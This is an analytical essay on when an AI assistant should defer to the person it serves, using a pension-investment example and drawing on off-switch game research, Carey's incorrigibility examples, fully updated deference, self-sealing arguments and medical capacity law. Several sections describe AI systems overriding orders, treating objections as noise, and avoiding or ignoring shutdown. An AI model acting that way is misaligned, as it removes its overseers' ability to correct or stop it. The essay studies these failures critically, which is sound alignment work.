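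Her mistakes in answering can justify obeying without asking. If the loss is 100 and the assistant is still only 60% sure, overriding her is worth −34 and carrying out her order is worth 0, so obeying is the better alternative to asking. Asking is worth 6 − 6v − 40f, where v is the rate of mistaken vetoes and f is the rate of mistaken approvals. Mistaken vetoes alone can't make this negative, but mistaken approvals do once their rate passes 15%. An assistant that people find hard to contradict might therefore do better to buy the shares as ordered than to suggest funds, at least if it can't make the suggestion less forcefully.

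Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a narrower model of error, a form of noisy rationality, in which

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

and a higher β means a more error-prone person. With β at 10, she wrongly refuses an action worth 10 about 27% of the time, but agrees to an action worth −100 only about once in 22,000 times. This makes asking look very safe when a wrong approval would be disastrous. Real people do not reliably become more careful as the stakes rise, and the woman may be worse at deciding about her pension than about her lunch. The formula with separate rates allows for that, but somebody has to supply the rates.

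### An error rate or a theory of errors

Wängberg and colleagues write that any type of irrationality "boils down to a probability of making a suboptimal choice". This is correct for a single yes-or-no question. Once the assistant has v and f, it doesn't matter whether she errs because of envy, haste or a misread form. The calculation therefore requires an error rate but not a theory of errors, contrary to the claim that an AI needs such a theory to decide when to defer.

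The estimate of the woman's error rate often does not have to be accurate. An assistant that is 60% sure of its answer should ask her regardless of whether she errs 5% or 35% of the time. If it is 95% sure, it needs to know whether her error rate is above or below 5%, which is much harder to establish. An assistant therefore needs to know more about people's errors as it becomes more confident in its own judgement.

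The assistant can also do better by using different error rates for different cases. Suppose it is 70% sure, with 10 at stake either way, so that overriding is worth 4 and asking is worth 7 − 10e, where e is the rate at which people err. If people err in 20% of their answers, asking everyone is worth 5. Suppose also that people who reply within ten seconds err 35% of the time, everyone else errs 5% of the time, and the two groups are the same size. Asking is then worth 3.5 with the quick repliers and 6.5 with the others. If the assistant could tell the groups apart beforehand, it would override the first and ask the second, for an average of 5.25. It would need a record of who tends to reply quickly, but it wouldn't need to know why quick replies are worse.

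A theory of human error becomes useful when nobody has a record for the kind of case at hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child "a big red off switch". They can say this without data on toddlers and switches because a toddler cannot understand what might be wrong with the car's driving. They add that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. This reasoning is a small theory of error, because it identifies a cause of error and uses it to distinguish between people whom nobody has tested.

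For the woman who wants an AI that imitates her dead mother, an assistant would likewise have to estimate the error rate from a likely cause of error, such as trust in a familiar voice. The estimate might be poor, but a rough one would be enough if a wrong override would do her great harm, because asking would then be the better choice even at quite a high error rate.

An error rate also assumes a standard of correctness. If the woman knows all the facts and still wants to beat her brother, one designer could put v near 0 and another could put it near 1 from identical records, because they use different standards.

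### When a rational person should not always decide

A person can reason perfectly and still give a bad answer because she lacks information that the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of someone who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that suits one version or the other, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

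| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks "Shall I run it?", her best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an AI can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person, even though it shares her goals.

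That reason disappears if the AI can tell her which code it has. She then runs the code only when it fits, and this policy is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can share everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. In the pension case, this supports telling the woman that there is no guarantee and then asking her. But they also found cases in which allowing a limited message, or giving the person more information, made the best policy less deferential.

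The AI might also misunderstand her. Neth imagines that Rob sometimes hears "no" when Alice has said "yes", or the reverse. When Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel, booking it is worth 40 and asking her first is worth 40.5. If he mishears her at a rate m, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41m, so he does better to book without asking once m passes about 1.2%.

Neth also doubts that every AI would value her answer. Free information is always worth having for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may reject free information because it might be misled. Updating correctly also takes so much computation that a real system could reasonably doubt it would always succeed.

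In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine three assumptions behind the original result: that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational, and that asking has no drawbacks. With one round, an AI that stands down gives up no later chances to learn or help. The time a question takes matters most when the AI is confident. At 95% confidence, even a faultless answer gains only 0.5, so asking would leave the woman worse off if it took more than 0.5 worth of her time. An assistant that asked about every train ticket would soon reach that point.

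### Learning from what she has already said

In the original game, the AI starts with beliefs about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the AI forms those beliefs. The person first sends a message listing some of her preferences. The AI uses the list to estimate her tastes and how unsure it should be about them, then decides whether to act, ask or do nothing.

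In the paper's example, a person tells the AI how much butter she prefers in risotto. She prefers 6.5 units to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on, and the AI uses these comparisons to work out a curve for how much she enjoys each amount. She is boundedly rational, which in the paper's main model means a form of noisy rationality, so both her list of preferences and her later answer can contain mistakes.

The results match the original game:

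| | AI certain of her tastes | AI unsure of her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Asking is never worse | Asking is always best |
| Boundedly rational person | Asking is never best | Asking is best if the AI is unsure enough compared with her errors |

If sending messages reduces the payoff, an AI that is certain never asks, even when the person is rational. Benavoli and colleagues also considered a person who cannot rank two options that are too close together, and one with several values that she cannot trade off against each other. The AI still had to be uncertain to defer to someone who makes mistakes.

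They then ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned from 30 noisy preferences. A version that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred to her. Three versions that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and their decisions were similar. The simulation mainly confirms the mathematics, but it also shows how an ordinary design choice can remove an AI's reason to ask. For example, an assistant that records "wants growth" in the woman's file without noting how sure it is loses its reason to check with her.

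The AI in these simulations knew how noisy the person was and that her errors were random, so it never had to work out whether a preference came from her tastes or from a recurring temptation. The model improves on the original because the AI learns from what she tells it, but the AI still starts with an account of her errors, which an assistant would have to work out.

### When she can hand every decision to an AI

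So far the AI has been deciding whether to trust the woman's judgement, but she can also decide whether to trust the AI's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) asks when a rational person should let an AI choose for her if she is unsure what it believes and values.

Letting it make every decision requires a great deal, even if it shares her values exactly. She must "totally trust" it. If she learns that it expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must then expect the same:

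E[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

This has to hold for every X and every t. If she learns that the AI expects the funds to earn at least £5,000, she must expect at least £5,000 too, and she must respond in the same way to its forecasts about her health, her house and everything else.

If their values might differ, she also needs to think the AI is almost perfectly aligned with her. This means that whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the AI believed and wanted, the AI would have to prefer it too. Herrmann and colleagues prove this for an AI that knows its own beliefs and values, given some assumptions about which actions are available.

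Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose she thinks rain is 50% likely and expects the AI to put it at either 60% or 40%. She also believes the AI is far too timid, and that it will certainly rain if the AI says 60% and certainly stay dry if it says 40%. She would disagree with both forecasts, but she should still let the AI handle any simple bet on rain, because its choices would be at least as good as any she could make on her own.

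An AI might also have access to better options. In another of their examples, Alice has access to three boxes with uncertain prizes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones. Both open a box only if its average prize is at least zero. If each is offered one of their boxes at random, Alice gets about 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.9. She would gain by letting Bob choose for her even if he were mildly misaligned and kept 1 for himself.

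The woman could therefore sensibly let an assistant choose between funds with similar risks, where it knows more about fees than she does, and keep the choice between safety and risk for herself. The assistant can choose between those funds without asking her and without any theory of her errors, because she has given it permission.

The extended version, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), suggests that a person could learn by trial and error when to delegate. Early simulations settled on the best policy, but the paper warns that this method becomes less useful as the stakes rise. An assistant learning the woman's error rate has the same problem, because she will invest her pension only once.

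People can also misjudge how closely an AI shares their preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models someone who delegates to save herself the effort of studying a problem, and shows how this mistake can distort her decision. She has still given the assistant permission, but her permission is then weaker evidence that it will choose well for her.

### Her right to decide has no weight in the sum

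In all these calculations, the woman's answer matters only as evidence about which option is better for her. If she answers at random, an assistant that leans towards the funds does no worse by ignoring her. Most people would object that the decision is hers because the pension is hers, however often she makes mistakes.

Designers could add a term, r, for the value of leaving the decision to her, apart from its results. For an assistant that is 95% sure, with 10 at stake either way, asking is then worth 9.5 − 10e + r, and the highest error rate at which it should ask rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + r/10. If r is 2, the assistant should ask unless she is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The game does not determine r, and designers could not infer it from records of her mistakes.

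*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a reason for including such a term. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences would not be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, even if everything that happened afterwards was the same. If the woman says no and the assistant buys the funds anyway, it has disregarded her, even if the funds do well.

A stronger design puts deference above results. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) splits an AI's goal into five parts, including deference, keeping its off switch available, telling the truth and doing its task. It sets the weights far enough apart that succeeding at the task cannot make up for failing to defer. The off-switch game has no such barrier because overriding a choice and disabling the switch are the same move in it, so an AI confident enough to override the woman would, by the same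 calculation, be confident enough to stop her from switching it off.

Strict deference also has trouble with the toddler in the car. If the car must always obey its passenger, the child can switch it off. To prevent that, the designers have to decide whose orders count, and the natural reason to exclude the toddler is that toddlers make too many mistakes.

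## What goes wrong when the model of human error is false

Calculations of when an assistant should defer assume that its model of the person it is helping is roughly right. The assistant may be unsure what the person wants, but the true answer is among the possibilities it considers, and it knows how often the person makes mistakes. If that model is false, the assistant can override the person with great confidence and treat any protests as further mistakes.

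### When a robot gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person. Only she knows what she values, but the robot learns about her values from her orders. It can carry out each order or do something else.

Every action has features, such as a fund's fee and its expected return. The value of an action *a* to her is

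θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

where each φ is how much of a feature the action has and each θ is how much she cares about that feature. She is noisily rational, so her chance of ordering an action is proportional to exp(value/β).

The paper measures a robot's obedience by the probability that it does what she ordered. Its "autonomy advantage" is

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the action she ordered]

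A robot can do better than one that always obeys only by sometimes disobeying. The best possible robot uses a person's orders so far to work out how likely each set of values is, then picks the action with the highest expected value. Milli and colleagues proved that this robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it always obeys only if the person is rational. As it learns her values, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her. With a more error-prone person, it eventually gains more from disobeying, but it takes longer to learn her values because her orders are poorer evidence.

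In the simulations, each round offered 10 actions with random amounts of 10 features, and the person gave each feature a random weight. The noise parameter β was 2. The robot estimated her weights by maximum likelihood, a simpler method than the ideal one, which picks the weights that would make her past orders most probable. It did better than a robot that always obeyed, and its advantage grew as it obeyed less often.

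With the simpler method, the robot chooses the same action even if it has the wrong error rate, β. If it assumes a β twice as high as the true one, it estimates every θ to be twice as large, which doesn't change which action is best. The ideal robot lacks this protection because it also relies on its starting beliefs about the person's values. But Milli and colleagues point out that real people are not noisily rational, and the protection doesn't cover other patterns of error.

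### A model that leaves something out

The paper's main warning is about features missing from the robot's model. Suppose the woman asks her assistant to invest some savings, and it considers only returns and fees:

| Fund | Expected return | Yearly fee | Holds arms companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 0.2% | Yes |
| B | 5% | 0.4% | No |
| C | 4% | 0.6% | Yes |

An investor orders fund B because she doesn't want to own arms companies. Her AI assistant's model of her values includes only returns and fees. B is exactly halfway between funds A and C on both, so its score is always halfway between theirs. No weights can make B score higher than both A and C, even weights that favor higher fees. If the assistant acts on its own estimate of her values, it will treat every order for B as a mistake and buy another fund.

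In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had obeyed blindly. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model. They still did better than if they had obeyed blindly, and eventually learned to ignore the extra features.

Extra features make a robot more obedient because they give it more ways to explain an order. If the assistant also recorded the colour of each fund's logo, and only B's was green, it might conclude that she likes green. That would be a poor explanation, but the assistant would still buy the right fund. With only one feature and 10 actions, only the actions with the most and the least of that feature could be best, so orders to take any of the other eight would look like mistakes. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather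 than too few.

An AI might also lose a feature it once had. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers systems that modify themselves to score well on a narrow measure. Such a system might discard a concept like consent because it seemed redundant. When people later complained about consent, the system would treat their corrections as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper does not claim to have shown this in deployed systems.

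### A check after ten orders

A robot cannot list the features it has left out, but it may notice that her orders make too little sense. Milli and colleagues propose this check:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, even those it disagrees with.
2. It takes each order separately, as though it were the first it had ever received, and estimates her values from that order alone.
3. It counts how often the action she ordered comes out best under those values.
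4. If the share is close to 100%, it starts to use its own judgement. Otherwise, it goes on obeying.

The check works because a maximum-likelihood robot agrees with a first order whenever some set of values could make it the best choice. If the robot's model is sound, orders that no values could justify should be rare. Every order for fund B fails the check, so the assistant would keep buying B without knowing why she wants it. In the simulations, the robot with the check did better than the robot without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

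The check's main attraction is that it treats an order the robot's model can't explain as evidence against the model rather than the person, but it can miss a great deal. Unless the options happen to line up as the three funds do, the check can detect a problem only when there are at least two more options than features. With 10 random actions, for instance, a model with nine or more features could explain any order, whatever it left out. An assistant with thousands of features choosing between the shares and a spread of funds would almost certainly pass. The first ten orders might also be for train tickets, which would give the assistant no evidence about what she wants in retirement.

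A robot can also pass this kind of check because it confuses two actions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an abstract example, adapted here to the woman's savings. Suppose one version of a fund pays out its income each year and another reinvests it. She always orders the first because she lives on the income. If the assistant's model treats buying either version as the same action, the assistant predicts all ten orders correctly. It then starts buying on its own and always picks the version that reinvests. Carey points out that if the action it failed to recognise were shutting down, the system could ignore shutdown orders for ever.

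*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes an earlier method for robots whose models may be incomplete. The robot gives less weight to a correction that its model cannot explain. This makes sense as a rule for learning, since it would keep the assistant from concluding that she likes green logos. It would be a bad rule for deciding whether to obey, because the assistant can follow an order for B without drawing any conclusion from it.

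### An error in the starting assumptions

Carey's main examples concern a faulty AI that ignores an order to shut down. They use cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI tries to serve a person's values while learning what they are. The AI chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The value of the risky action depends on which of two kinds of taste, 0 or 1, the person has. Both are equally likely, and only she knows which is hers. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the AI counts a large loss as a large gain:

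| | True value | Value according to the faulty AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, taste 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky action, taste 1 | −50 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty AI is unsure of her taste and learns from what she says, but nothing she says can change its decision, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of cases the AI is faulty and her taste is 1, so it loses 50. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5, while everything else that can happen raises it by at most 1.45.

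Letting the human order a shutdown makes no difference, because the faulty AI expects to do better by carrying on. If the programmers make the AI obey that order regardless of its calculations, she can earn 0.9 on average, since a working AI earns 1 and a faulty one shuts down and earns 0. But the faulty AI will still avoid reaching the point where she can shut it down, if it can.

Carey also considered rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward made even the working AI shut down when nobody had asked it to. If the reward equaled what the AI expected to get by continuing, the result depended on whether it could gain even slightly by avoiding the switch.

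The earlier proofs that an AI will defer assume that it draws correct conclusions about a person's values from the evidence, so they do not apply when its model of human error is false. Carey says that a wrong prior, meaning the AI's beliefs before it has any evidence, causes the same problem. Carey wants shutdown to depend on a small, simple module that people can check separately from the rest of the system. In the pension case, the assistant should stop when the woman tells it to, whatever it believes about why she said so.

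### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, an AI has a reason to defer while it is unsure what a person wants. Yudkowsky objects that once the AI has learned all it expects to learn from people, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to consult them. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose the assistant thinks the woman is equally likely to want safety, growth or money for her son. The result is worth 10 if the assistant pursues the right aim and 0 otherwise. She knows her aim but is a less skilful investor, so leaving the decision to her is worth 6.

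| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guesses her aim and acts | 3.3 |
| Leaves the decision to her | 6 |
| Watches her until it knows her aim, then acts, at a cost of 1 for the delay | 9 |

If the AI has to choose between the first two options, it should defer. If it can watch her first, it prefers to learn from her and then decide for itself. It also has a reason not to let her switch it off in the meantime, because it would lose the 9 it expects to achieve.

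*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* grants that this may be acceptable if the AI has learned her preferences perfectly. But suppose she wants the shares because they carry a vote that could save the factory where her father worked, and the assistant never considered that aim. By Bayes' rule,

P(aim | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | aim) × P(aim)

so an aim that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Her protests can only move the assistant between safety, growth and her son. With enough evidence, it may become almost certain of one of them, and all three are wrong.

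*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a more absurd example, of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI has a reason to ask which colour that is, because it isn't sure, but it has no reason to ask whether people want paperclips at all if every possibility it considers involves them.

Designers cannot easily solve this by making the AI believe that it will never learn what people value, because an AI that expects to learn nothing from the woman has no reason to consult her. The problem may be far off for an assistant that has known her for only a month and still has much to learn. In the examples in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, even the AIs that didn't shut down when told to mostly waited for more information or acted cautiously, and were unlikely to carry out the plan that the person had just refused. But those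 AIs had a fairly accurate idea of how often a refusal was a mistake.

### A refusal that doesn't change the decision

An AI can stop deferring long before it has learned everything, as Rob can in Neth's hotel example. If Rob starts out 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel and thinks that 2% of her answers are misleading, her refusal lowers his confidence to 15.5%. But he values the booking at 45 if she would like it and −5 if she wouldn't. He still expects it to be worth about 2.8, so he would book the hotel despite her refusal.

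A better microphone would help if Rob, the AI, had trouble hearing Alice, but people also lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. Neth thinks that an AI with a good understanding of people will therefore allow for misleading answers. He accepts that Rob's reasoning is sensible if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable, but it can look terrible if they are strange. He imagines an AI that is confident in a plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, although the plan will permanently turn the sky orange.

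Neth's point about starting beliefs seems to me the most damaging to the whole approach. Making an AI uncertain about people's values was meant to spare its designers from having to specify those values correctly. If the AI will defer only when its starting beliefs are right, the designers have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard. Keeping the AI ignorant doesn't reliably solve the problem either, since Garber and colleagues found cases in which a less informed AI deferred less.

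### Theories that explain away objections

Rob needed only a general suspicion that some answers are misleading, but a theory of errors can give an AI a specific reason to dismiss each answer. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she has a bias against admitting she likes such a plain flavor.

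Zarefsky (2014) calls an argument self-sealing if its advocate can reinterpret any apparent challenge to it as support. For example, the assistant might believe that the pension order came from envy and that envious people deny being envious. If the woman then says, "This has nothing to do with my brother," the assistant would take her denial as evidence of envy.

Sometimes such a theory is right. A man who has gambled away his rent may well deny that he has a problem, and his denial is then poor evidence that he hasn't. How much the woman's denial should count depends on how often people deny envy when they are envious and when they are not. Suppose the assistant starts out 80% sure that she is envious:

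| Envious people who deny it | Other people who deny it | Probability of envy if she denies it | Probability of envy if she admits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 57% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 88% | 44% |

In the first row, her denial counts against the theory. In the second, asking her is pointless, because the assistant will believe the same thing whatever she says. In the third, her denial makes the assistant more confident, so an admission would have to make it less confident, because the two results, weighted by how likely each answer is, always average out to the original 80%. An assistant that would become surer of her envy whichever answer she gave is reasoning incorrectly, even if she is envious.

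The assistant must therefore get the percentages in the first two columns from somewhere other than its argument with her. It might be entitled to discount her denial if it settled on them before she spoke, using records of people whose motives later became clear, but not if it chose them afterwards to save its theory.

### Removing inconvenient feedback

A company can apply a theory of errors in the same way to thousands of people at once. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of answers. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether developers should correct these ratings for the psychological effects that influence them. They wonder whether the "true" values behind the ratings correspond to anything real, and whether a correction might remove valuable information. They also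 ask whether someone could abuse corrections to "intentionally remove inconvenient feedback", but do not report a case of this.

People can become indecisive when they have to make choices with moral implications, such as who should get a kidney. A developer might treat this hesitation as noise and remove it. But people may hesitate because neither option is clearly better, and an AI ought to learn that.

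Removing ratings can also make a product look much more popular than it is. Suppose 1,000 customers rate an assistant that moves their money from shares into funds, and 300 of them object. The company decides that 200 of those who objected are overconfident investors and deletes their ratings. The share who object falls from 30% to 12.5%. The remaining data would look the same whether the company was protecting the fees it earns from the funds or sincerely believed its theory. It would help to know whether the company looked just as hard for overconfident investors among the 700 who did not object.

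Some ratings misrepresent what people think. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 but suspects that two other people will give it 6. If she is right, giving it 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median would be 6 either way, so a developer who used the median could limit this kind of exaggeration without deciding who was exaggerating. The median would not correct an error that most of the raters shared.

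### What should count against a theory

Several signs suggest that an assistant is protecting its theory of errors from correction:

- **It finds a new error whenever the last one fails.** The assistant first says that the woman is hasty. She waits a week and repeats the order, and it says that she is stubborn.
- **It redefines its terms.** The University of Idaho's *Self-Sealing Arguments* warns about words such as "true" and "enough", and about claims that become true only because someone has quietly changed a definition. An assistant might predict that she would agree if she thought about it enough, then say that she can't have thought about it enough because she still disagrees.
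- **It takes the credit for good results and blames bad ones on something else.** Zarefsky found this pattern in the public statements of John Foster Dulles, an American Secretary of State, on subjects such as the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death. The assistant might count a rise in the funds as proof that it was right to override her and put a fall down to the market.
- **It finds errors only in people who disagree with it.** The woman could agree to the funds out of fear, or because she is tired of arguing, but the assistant never questions her agreement.

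A sound theory makes claims that could turn out to be wrong, and the assistant should be able to say in advance what would count against them. In the pension case, it might commit itself to the following:

| What the assistant claims | What should count against it |
|---|---|
| She gave the order in haste. | She gives the same order after a week. |
| She believes in the guarantee. | She correctly explains that there isn't one, and still wants the shares. |
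| She would disown her wish to beat her brother. | On a calm day, she admits to the wish and stands by it. |
| People who give such orders usually regret them. | Most people who got the shares they ordered do not regret it. |
| She cares only about returns and fees. | Her orders make no sense on any weighting of the two. |

This evidence need not be decisive, because she may have misunderstood the question about the guarantee or regret the purchase without admitting it. But if none of it would lower the assistant's confidence, the assistant's claims about her no longer depend on anything she says or does.

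The assistant also cannot test the claim about regret if it overrides every order it considers mistaken, because the people who gave those orders never own the shares they asked for. To find out how many would have regretted them, it would have to carry out some of those orders or look for people who gave the same order to an ordinary broker.

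## Deciding by procedure, stakes and reversibility instead

Doctors often have to decide whether to let a patient make what looks like a terrible mistake. They follow a procedure, because they have no general theory of how people go wrong about their own values. If a procedure is good enough when someone refuses an amputation, it might be good enough for a pension order. In that case, an AI could know when to defer without a theory of human error.

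### Testing whether a patient can decide

*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old patient with diabetes and gangrene in her left foot. Surgeons recommend amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor, who has known her for 15 years, worries that she has become more confused over the past year and now seems depressed.

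Appelbaum, a psychiatrist, recommends testing the four abilities that legal standards generally require. An assistant could adapt his questions to the pension order:

| Ability | What the patient has to do | What an assistant might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | State a decision, without constantly reversing it | Which do you want me to buy? |
| Understanding | Explain the condition and the options in her own words | What could happen to the price of these shares? |
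| Appreciation | Accept that the facts apply to her | What would you live on if the company failed? |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and give reasons | What makes the shares better than the funds? |

A patient can understand a fact without appreciating it. She may explain that untreated gangrene kills and still insist that her own foot is healthy. The test of reasoning concerns how she reaches her decision, not what she decides, because patients have a right to make choices that other people find unreasonable. If the woman with gangrene has all four abilities, she may refuse the operation, even though she will probably die without it.

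Doctors should also try to restore a patient's abilities before they take the decision away from her. They can treat a fever, reduce sedation or bring in someone she trusts if she is too frightened to listen. Appelbaum advises testing her on at least two occasions if possible. If she still fails, the doctors look for instructions she left earlier or turn to her family.

The procedure often fails in practice. In one study that Appelbaum cites, researchers estimated that as many as 48% of 302 hospital patients could not competently consent to treatment, but the staff looking after them had noticed only about a quarter of these. In another, five doctors watched recordings of assessments and judged who was competent. Their agreement scored 0.14 on kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Giving doctors explicit legal standards raised the score to 0.46. But doctors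 can agree and still be wrong, and Appelbaum acknowledges that there is no clear standard for checking their verdicts.

### An unwise decision is not enough

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out when someone may decide on an adult's behalf. Others must assume that the adult has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision, unless somebody establishes that she lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as incapable, and they may not treat her as incapable "merely because" her decision is unwise. According to the Act's official notes, people with capacity have a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions".

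The abilities in the English test differ a little from Appelbaum's. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. She needs to retain the information only long enough to decide, and other people must explain it in a way that suits her. The information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way.

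If an assistant applied these rules to the pension order, all four women would keep the right to buy the shares. The woman who believes in the guarantee doesn't yet understand what she is buying, but she could follow a one-sentence explanation, so the assistant would have to give her one. The woman who planned badly has not weighed the purchase against next year's rent, but she could if somebody mentioned the rent. The woman who envies her brother and the woman who likes risk can already do everything the test requires.

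The procedure therefore identifies people who cannot make the decision, not orders that are mistaken. It offers everyone else help, then lets them make mistakes. This seriously challenges the claim that an AI needs a theory of errors. If a society is willing to let people make mistakes about their own lives, nobody has to detect those mistakes to know whether to defer.

Capacity tests do assume something about sound reasoning. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), an earlier paper by Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso, calls the fourth skill "manipulating information rationally". Allais and Savage disagreed about what that involves, but both would easily pass a capacity test. Appelbaum thinks that only patients at the very bottom of the range of performance should fail, so assessors need to recognise only gross failures of reasoning, about which people mostly agree.

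In practice, assessors apply a stricter test when a decision is likely to have serious consequences. Appelbaum defends this "sliding scale", though he notes that some commentators object to it. The woman with gangrene would need to perform relatively well to refuse the amputation. If she had agreed to it, her doctor would probably have worried less about the same confusion. Testing people harder when they choose badly involves a larger assumption, because the assessor must already have a view about which choice is bad. An assistant that questioned only orders for single shares would be making the same kind of assumption.

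### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed what justifies such tests in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalists interfere with a choice only when it is uninformed, involuntary or made without the capacity to decide. Hard paternalists will also interfere with an informed and voluntary choice if it is bad enough for the person who makes it.

John Stuart Mill described a man about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If there is time, and the man says that he knows about the bridge and enjoys the danger, a soft paternalist would let him cross, but a hard paternalist might still stop him.

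Feinberg also allowed people to interfere briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary. An assistant could therefore hold the pension order while it asks about the guarantee. If the woman believes in the guarantee, a soft paternalist can refuse to treat the order as voluntary until she knows the truth. If she knows the odds and likes them, only a hard paternalist would stop her.

Her envy is harder to classify. Feinberg thought that strong emotion could make a choice less voluntary, and he required a choice to be more fully voluntary when the possible harm was greater or harder to undo. But he gave no way to measure how much envy is too much. Soft paternalists who want to cover such cases need an account of which feelings interfere with a choice and which are ordinary reasons for it, and that account would be a large part of a theory of error.

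### Deferring while sure that someone is wrong

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) use a medical example to explain what it would mean for an AI to defer. Allan is a bedridden but alert patient. His doctor, Betty, is confident that an anaesthetic would help him sleep, but she expects him to refuse it. The law still requires her to ask for his consent, and she may not slip the drug in with his other medicines.

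An AI that deferred in this sense would leave certain decisions to people even if it believed it knew better what was right or what they would later prefer. This differs from the off-switch calculations, in which an AI stops asking once it is confident enough. Betty's duty is the same however confident she is. Such a rule protects Allan from doctors whose confidence comes from false beliefs about him, since they will feel just as sure as doctors who are right. But it also means some patients will refuse a drug that would have helped them.

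Betty's rule would have the assistant in the pension case state its objection and then buy the shares. The assistant could do this without knowing why the woman wanted them. It would still rely partly on the capacity test, because it would need to know that the decision was hers and that she was alert enough to make it.

Critch and Krueger also warn that an AI can defer too much. If an AI that runs a city's electrical grid shuts it down because one person tells it to, many people could suffer or die. Feinberg's distinction does not cover this case, because he was discussing choices that harm only the person who makes them. An AI that refused would be protecting the rest of the city, so it would not need a theory of that person's errors, just as an AI would not need one to stop the woman from gambling away her son's half of the pension.

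Even deciding to hand something over to a person can require a model of that person. Critch and Krueger point out that a self-driving car has to allow for a driver's reaction time when it gives back control. If it leaves her half a second, she has no real chance to decide. An assistant makes a similar mistake if it asks about the pension at midnight, among 12 other questions.

### Correcting only the facts

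An AI could follow the rule in *Constructive Alignment* against letting factual errors grow without judging anyone's ends. The paper calls this constraint "Epistemic Integrity" and writes it, for each belief behind a person's preferences, as

E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ)

Here bₜ is the belief now, bₜ₊₁ is the belief after the AI acts, and ℰ measures how wrong a belief is. One measure of error that the paper suggests for forecasts, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability someone gave and what turned out to be the case. If the woman is 90% sure of a guarantee that does not exist, her error is 0.9² = 0.81. In an invented example, the assistant can change it as follows:

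| What the assistant does | How sure she is afterwards | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Praises her for choosing something safe | 95% | 0.90 |
| Says nothing and buys the shares | 90% | 0.81 |
| Tells her there is no guarantee | 5% | 0.0025 |

Only the praise breaks the constraint. An assistant that saw her mistake and carried out the order without telling her would still satisfy the constraint, which is surely not good enough. *Constructive Alignment* says that an AI "may also help" to reduce errors where reliable evidence is available, but designers should require that help for the pension order.

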